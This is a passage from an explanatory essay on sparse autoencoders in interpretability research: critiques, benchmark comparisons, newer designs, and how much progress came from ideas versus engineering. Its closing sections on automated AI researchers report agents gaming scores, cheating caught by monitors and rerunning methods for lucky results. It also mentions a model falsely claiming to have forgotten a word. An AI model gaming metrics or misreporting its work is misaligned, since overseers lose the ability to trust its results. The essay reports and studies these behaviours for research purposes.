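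His main criticism, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic kept presenting carefully chosen demonstrations without showing that its method could compete with others on a practical task. He also thought the company's publicity oversold the results, and wondered whether the research was partly "safety washing". As an example of the harm, he mentioned a policy document that said recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

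Several people replied that the venture capital firm a16z, not Anthropic, had made that claim, and that Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Others defended the paper for answering the open question of whether the method works on a large model at all. One asked why steering Claude didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen the edits after seeing which latents they had, and hadn't compared them with other ways of making the same changes.

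This answer is mostly right. Templeton and colleagues compared latents with simpler directions in a few cases, but they acknowledge that they had not rigorously evaluated the latents against other steering methods. People on the market bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten on a comparable model within a year. Its creator invited people to argue that they had, then resolved it to "no" in June 2025 only on the presumption that they had not.

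### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier to detect something from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

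Each latent probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The quality measure was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

The team tested whether someone who chooses a method for each dataset using separate validation data would do better with latent probes among the options. Comparing each side's best result on the test data would have favoured the side with more versions to try. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option would slightly lower average performance.

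The team had expected latents to help most when data was poor, because a probe on meaningful units should need fewer examples. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer as rare as 5% of the examples, and corrupted up to half of the labels. Latent probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language. Dictionary size, from 16,000 to 1 million latents, made relatively little difference.

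Korznikov and colleagues cite two more negative results from 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes on latents did, especially when the requests were unlike the training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, compared ways of detecting concepts and steering models, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. Prompting steered models best, and subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did.

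Some of the gap may be due to flaws in current autoencoders. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder, for example, made single latents much better at detecting concepts. But a probe is trained directly on labels for the concept, while an autoencoder spreads its capacity over everything in the activations and leaves some of it out. A larger dictionary is therefore unlikely to match a probe when researchers know in advance which concept they want to detect and have labels for it.

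### Finding what nobody asked about

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest what to look for, because they are trained without assumptions about which features a model represents. A probe for deception can only detect what its designers thought to label. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features that represent black and white pieces, but the model turned out to represent the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

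In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word within a single conversation. The researchers looked at the latents active just before the answer and found one for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to look for. When they clamped it to twice its highest observed activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

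In a few such cases, the researchers also tried the simple alternative of subtracting the activations on one or more negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same examples that had led them to a latent. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. This evidence is limited because it covers only a few cases, in all of which the team had already found a latent. It also conflicts somewhat with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested detection rather than steering and found that latents didn't help even with very few examples.

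The faults described above matter less when a dictionary is used for discovery. A latent that misses "short" is a poor detector of words that start with S, but it still shows that the model represents first letters. Missing latents are a bigger problem, since researchers can't use a dictionary to discover a feature it lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested some uses close to discovery, such as finding misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets. Latents looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results.

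Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, a post in Anthropic's updates called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. In 2022, people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would do more and produce a full list of features.

### The next five hurdles

In *The Next Five Hurdles*, an essay in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important problem, followed by how to get from millions of features to an understanding of the whole model. After a year of progress, he saw five further hurdles. He was optimistic about them because researchers had barely explored them and could work on several at once, whereas superposition had held up almost everything else.

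Besides missing features, Templeton and colleagues had described several obstacles in May that a larger dictionary for one layer does not remove. They were concerned that a model may spread a feature over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it. Attention blocks may have a superposition problem of their own. The weights between features may also include many accidental connections, which would make it hard to trace how one feature causes another.

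Two newer designs address some of them by changing what the latents have to reconstruct. Instead of copying its input, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP block, x, and predicts what comes out, y:

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where y is the block's output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. Each latent describes a step in the computation, because its encoder direction shows what the block responds to and its decoder direction shows what the block adds as a result. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are better than sparse autoencoders for interpreting models.

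A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers as input and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latents. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten separate autoencoders would each need a latent for it, while a crosscoder needs only one latent with ten decoder directions. A crosscoder can also find features that no single layer contains in full.

Both designs still reward having few active latents, which favors absorbing general features into specific ones. Korznikov and colleagues have not yet tried their random baselines on either design.

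## How much came from ideas and how much from engineering

Anthropic and OpenAI reached millions of latents in 2024 with autoencoders whose designs were mostly old. "Engineering" is too broad a term for the whole advance, so it helps to separate four kinds of contribution. A new idea is a concept or design that nobody had used before, and it changes what researchers look for or build. A borrowed method comes from older work with a different aim. A training fix makes a given design train better without changing how the finished autoencoder works. Scale means more latents, data and computing power, plus the infrastructure needed to use them.

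| Kind | Advance | First appearance | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | Showing when training produces superposition | 2022 | A toy network stores five features in two dimensions; no figure for a language model |
| New idea | Training dead latents on what the live ones miss | 2023 | Lower loss than with fresh random weights |
| New idea | Gated autoencoder | 2024, with a gate from 2017 | About half as many active latents for the same downstream loss, at many of the places tested |
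| Borrowed method | Sparse autoencoder | 1996 to 2006 | Almost complete recovery of 512 artificial features |
| Borrowed method | TopK | 2013 | Lower error than ReLU at the same L0, with a gap that widens in larger dictionaries |
| Borrowed method | Training loss as a target | Standard practice, adopted here by April 2024 | Not measured |
| Training fix | Gradual increase of the L1 penalty | April 2024 | Under 1% of latents dead in Anthropic's default recipe, but 65% at 34 million latents |
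| Training fix | AuxK and the matched start | 2024 | Up to 90% dead with no remedy (2 million latents, GPT-2 small); 7% dead with both (16 million, GPT-4) |
| Scale | Sparse GPU kernels | 2024 | Up to almost six times less computation |
| Scale | From 1 million to 16 million latents on GPT-4 | 2024 | Predicted error down from 0.36 to 0.30 |
| Scale | From 1 million to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Latents for concepts about 11 times rarer |

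The effects are in different units and come from different models, so nobody can add them up. Some of the labels are also debatable.

AuxK counts as a training fix because it is used only during training. But it relies on the principle that dead latents should learn what the live ones fail to reconstruct, which was new when Bricken and Templeton built it into resampling in 2023. OpenAI's contribution was mainly to find a way to do this with little compute.

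Gao and colleagues at OpenAI borrowed TopK, an older rule meant for classifying images, but they had to find out by experiment whether it would work on a language model. One of them later wrote that it had consistently beaten every alternative they tried at small scale.

Anthropic's use of the training loss as a target is the hardest item to classify. The table lists it as borrowed because machine learning teams routinely lower losses. But adopting it was a research decision, which Anthropic made after a more principled measure, based on total information, had failed on language models. Researchers also can't measure its effect by how much it lowers the loss, as they can for a training fix, because the decision was to use the loss as the measure.

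### 256 times as many latents

Anthropic's largest dictionary had 131,072 latents in October 2023 and 33,554,432 in May 2024:

33,554,432 / 131,072 = 2²⁵ / 2¹⁷ = 2⁸ = 256

That is eight doublings in about seven months. But only about 11.7 million latents in the larger dictionary were live, about 90 times the 2023 total of 131,072. Live latents probably grew by somewhat more than that, because some of the 2023 latents must have been dead too.

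If Anthropic had lost only 7% of its latents, as OpenAI did, the number of live latents would have grown by a factor of 238 instead of 90. A training fix can therefore make a large difference, but only in a dictionary large enough to need it, so it would be wrong to credit scale with a factor of 256 and ideas with the rest.

This makes it impossible to divide the credit. Suppose a dictionary of 131,072 latents has no dead latents with or without a remedy, while in a dictionary of 33.5 million, 90% are dead without the remedy and 7% with it. These percentages are similar to OpenAI's, though its 90% came from a smaller dictionary.

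| | Live latents without the remedy | Live latents with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | 0.13 million | 0.13 million |
| Large dictionary | 3.4 million | 31.2 million |

If researchers enlarge the dictionary and then add the remedy, size adds 3.2 million live latents and the remedy adds 27.9 million, so the remedy seems to account for 90% of the gain. If they add the remedy first, it does nothing, and the whole gain is credited to size. Both calculations are correct, and their average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives the remedy 45%. This average is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show what caused the growth.

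Even the average requires results for every combination of parts. Eight parts that can each be present or absent require 2⁸ = 256 training runs. Renting hardware for one dictionary of 16 million latents might cost roughly $40,000, so all the runs would cost about $10 million, and nobody has done them. Small dictionaries are a poor substitute. OpenAI's ReLU autoencoders had few dead latents at sizes of 131,072 latents and below, so AuxK would have seemed almost pointless in tests at those sizes.

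### The case for engineering

The core of the method was between 11 and 28 years old by 2024, and later papers changed little of it. Several readers noticed this as soon as the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw few innovations and mostly existing techniques applied to a larger model. He was pleased that this had worked, but in his view all the old challenges remained. Joseph Bloom, who had trained the GPT-2 dictionaries, agreed that the paper's point was basically scale. He added that criticising it for not proving interpretability useful was unproductive if that had never been its goal. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, who brief policymakers for Palisade Research, wrote that Anthropic had scaled up its approach "with minimal algorithmic improvements".

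Few others could have done the same. A reader replying to Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) said that independent researchers could run some of the tests Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. Bloom compared the problem to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for anyone to do alone. Both computing power and skilled people were scarce. In a spring 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic estimated that the world had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Its own team filled 17 of them, and it had hired 10 people in 2023.

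The engineering also involved more than buying chips. Strad, summarising a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, describes how shuffling the activations became a growing bottleneck as the data approached petabytes. The team had to decide when to stop patching quick code and design a new way of shuffling. This fits the prediction in *Towards Monosemanticity* that engineering would matter more as dictionaries grew.

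The best reply to these readers is that most of what changed between the October 2023 paper and the May 2024 paper appeared in full in neither. Anthropic had described the new training recipe in an April update, and the Transformer Circuits Thread version of the May paper gives only a brief overview and refers to that update for details. With the 2023 recipe, larger dictionaries often had a higher loss than smaller ones. So some of the "existing techniques" were only a few weeks old, and scaling up without them would have failed.

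This reply weakens the claim that everything came from scale, but it doesn't help the case for ideas much, because the April changes were training fixes, which most people would call engineering. A better argument for ideas is that the four kinds leave out what researchers learned by experimenting on the finished dictionaries, such as how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent. Casper, who was disappointed by the paper overall, still called it "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights".

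### The case for ideas

Sparse coding had existed for 26 years when *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, and it had mostly been used to study vision and classify images. Superposition gave researchers a reason to try it on language models, and within three months Sharkey's team and Anthropic were both working on sparse autoencoders.

Yun's team applied dictionary learning to BERT in 2021, before *Toy Models of Superposition*, so that paper wasn't strictly necessary for someone to try this. Their method was held back by its slowness, and a one-pass encoder of the kind Ranzato's team described in 2006 would have made it much faster. The episode can be read as a failure to borrow the right method, which is closer to an engineering problem than to a missing idea.

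Ideas also helped by ruling out some approaches. Brian Chen's experiments persuaded Anthropic to stop trying to build models with monosemantic neurons, and the team favoured autoencoders partly because it worried that classical dictionary learning might be "too strong". These decisions let the team concentrate on one approach, which scaled well. But the reasoning behind both decisions had gaps, and this success doesn't prove that the abandoned approaches would have failed.

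The strongest evidence that ideas mattered is that scaling needed a measurable target. Researchers couldn't fit a scaling law or try hundreds of small changes while they had to compare dictionaries by reading latents by hand. Using the training loss as the target made both possible. The best counterargument is that the loss was convenient but not necessarily a good target. When Korznikov's team tested dictionaries on artificial data, those that reconstructed the data equally well differed widely in how many true features they had found. Some of the rapid progress in 2024 may have come from settling for a measure that improves almost automatically as dictionaries get larger.

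The project needed both ideas and engineering, so it is more useful to ask which was harder to replace. Two groups arrived at sparse autoencoders for language models within months of each other. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also found different ways to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, both in the same spring. This suggests that good ideas were fairly easy to come by once *Toy Models of Superposition* had set out the problem. Dictionaries with more than 10 million latents needed a large engineering team and a lot of computing power, and the public suites have still not reached that size. Engineering therefore seems to have been scarcer than ideas from October 2023 to June 2024. It is much harder to judge this for 2022, when someone first had to pose the problem.

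### Could AI researchers have done it?

If this progress came mostly from engineering towards a measurable target, AI systems might make similar progress early, before they are any good at judging which research is worth doing. This argument assumes that the work was measurable, that AI can do measurable research, that the measure tracks what people want, and that someone can choose the measure.

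Progress could be measured automatically for only part of this period. AuxK, the penalty schedule, the GPU kernels and the choice of learning rates all improved a number that a computer can calculate without human help. But in 2023 Anthropic still judged dictionaries largely by reading latents, and no one in 2022 had a metric showing that sparse autoencoders were worth trying.

There is now strong evidence that AI can do measurable research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one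 GPU, received a score and tried again, sharing their results on a forum. The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

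Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly luck. But the agents' ability to try many things quickly is the advantage in question. Starting the agents from a human idea also didn't improve their results.

The agents' work resembles the history of sparse autoencoders in that it relied heavily on borrowed methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed one published approach, and when the researchers removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tested this only once. An agent like this could well have found the 2013 paper on TopK, tried the method on a small model and kept it.

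*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested something even closer to the work of 2024. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 2.3 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

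Some of the engineering of 2024 would be harder to automate this way because it dealt with problems that appear only in large runs. An agent running 30-minute tests on dictionaries of 32,768 latents would have had little reason to invent AuxK. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about alignment failures that appear only during long tasks, since each test of a fix would take much longer. Ordinary work also remains difficult for AI. Hong reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from its work.

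#### When the number is the wrong one

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the measure matches what people want. Anthropic's training loss included the L1 penalty. An agent told to minimise that loss could have tuned the penalty schedule very well, but would have had no reason to propose removing the penalty, since a design without one can't be scored on the same loss. An agent told to lower reconstruction error at a fixed L0 might have found TopK, but it would also have been rewarded for absorbing general features into specific ones.

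Automated researchers already run into this problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which models often raised the score on a task while misunderstanding its intent, and sometimes cheated brazenly. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

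*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even without sabotage by the systems doing the research. Sparse autoencoders are a mild example of such an error, because well-intentioned human researchers spent years using automated interpretability scores that random models can also achieve.

#### Choosing what to measure

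Someone also has to decide which problems and measures are worth pursuing, and the evidence that AI can do this is weak. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. They used 92 pairs for which the researchers felt confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

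Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Choosing between Gated and TopK autoencoders is also a choice between two answers to the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but Baig and colleagues also found signs that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

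Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over to this task. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, so these results can't establish which model has the best judgement, but they make it unlikely that any of the models comes close to 77%.

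The test has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the test measured agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the human raters had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had used few tokens and no web search. But a different kind of test supports the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. By analogy, a model reading the literature of early 2022 might have suggested studying polysemantic neurons, but would probably not have suggested training a sparse autoencoder on the activations.

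*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving AI the tasks that have an easily checked numerical result, while people decide which numbers are worth raising. Feature absorption shows how this could work for sparse autoencoders. Chanin's team defined an absorption rate that others could measure, and Bussmann's team then lowered it with Matryoshka autoencoders. An AI researcher asked to lower that rate might well have found a similar design, but someone first had to notice that the latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short" and see that this mattered.
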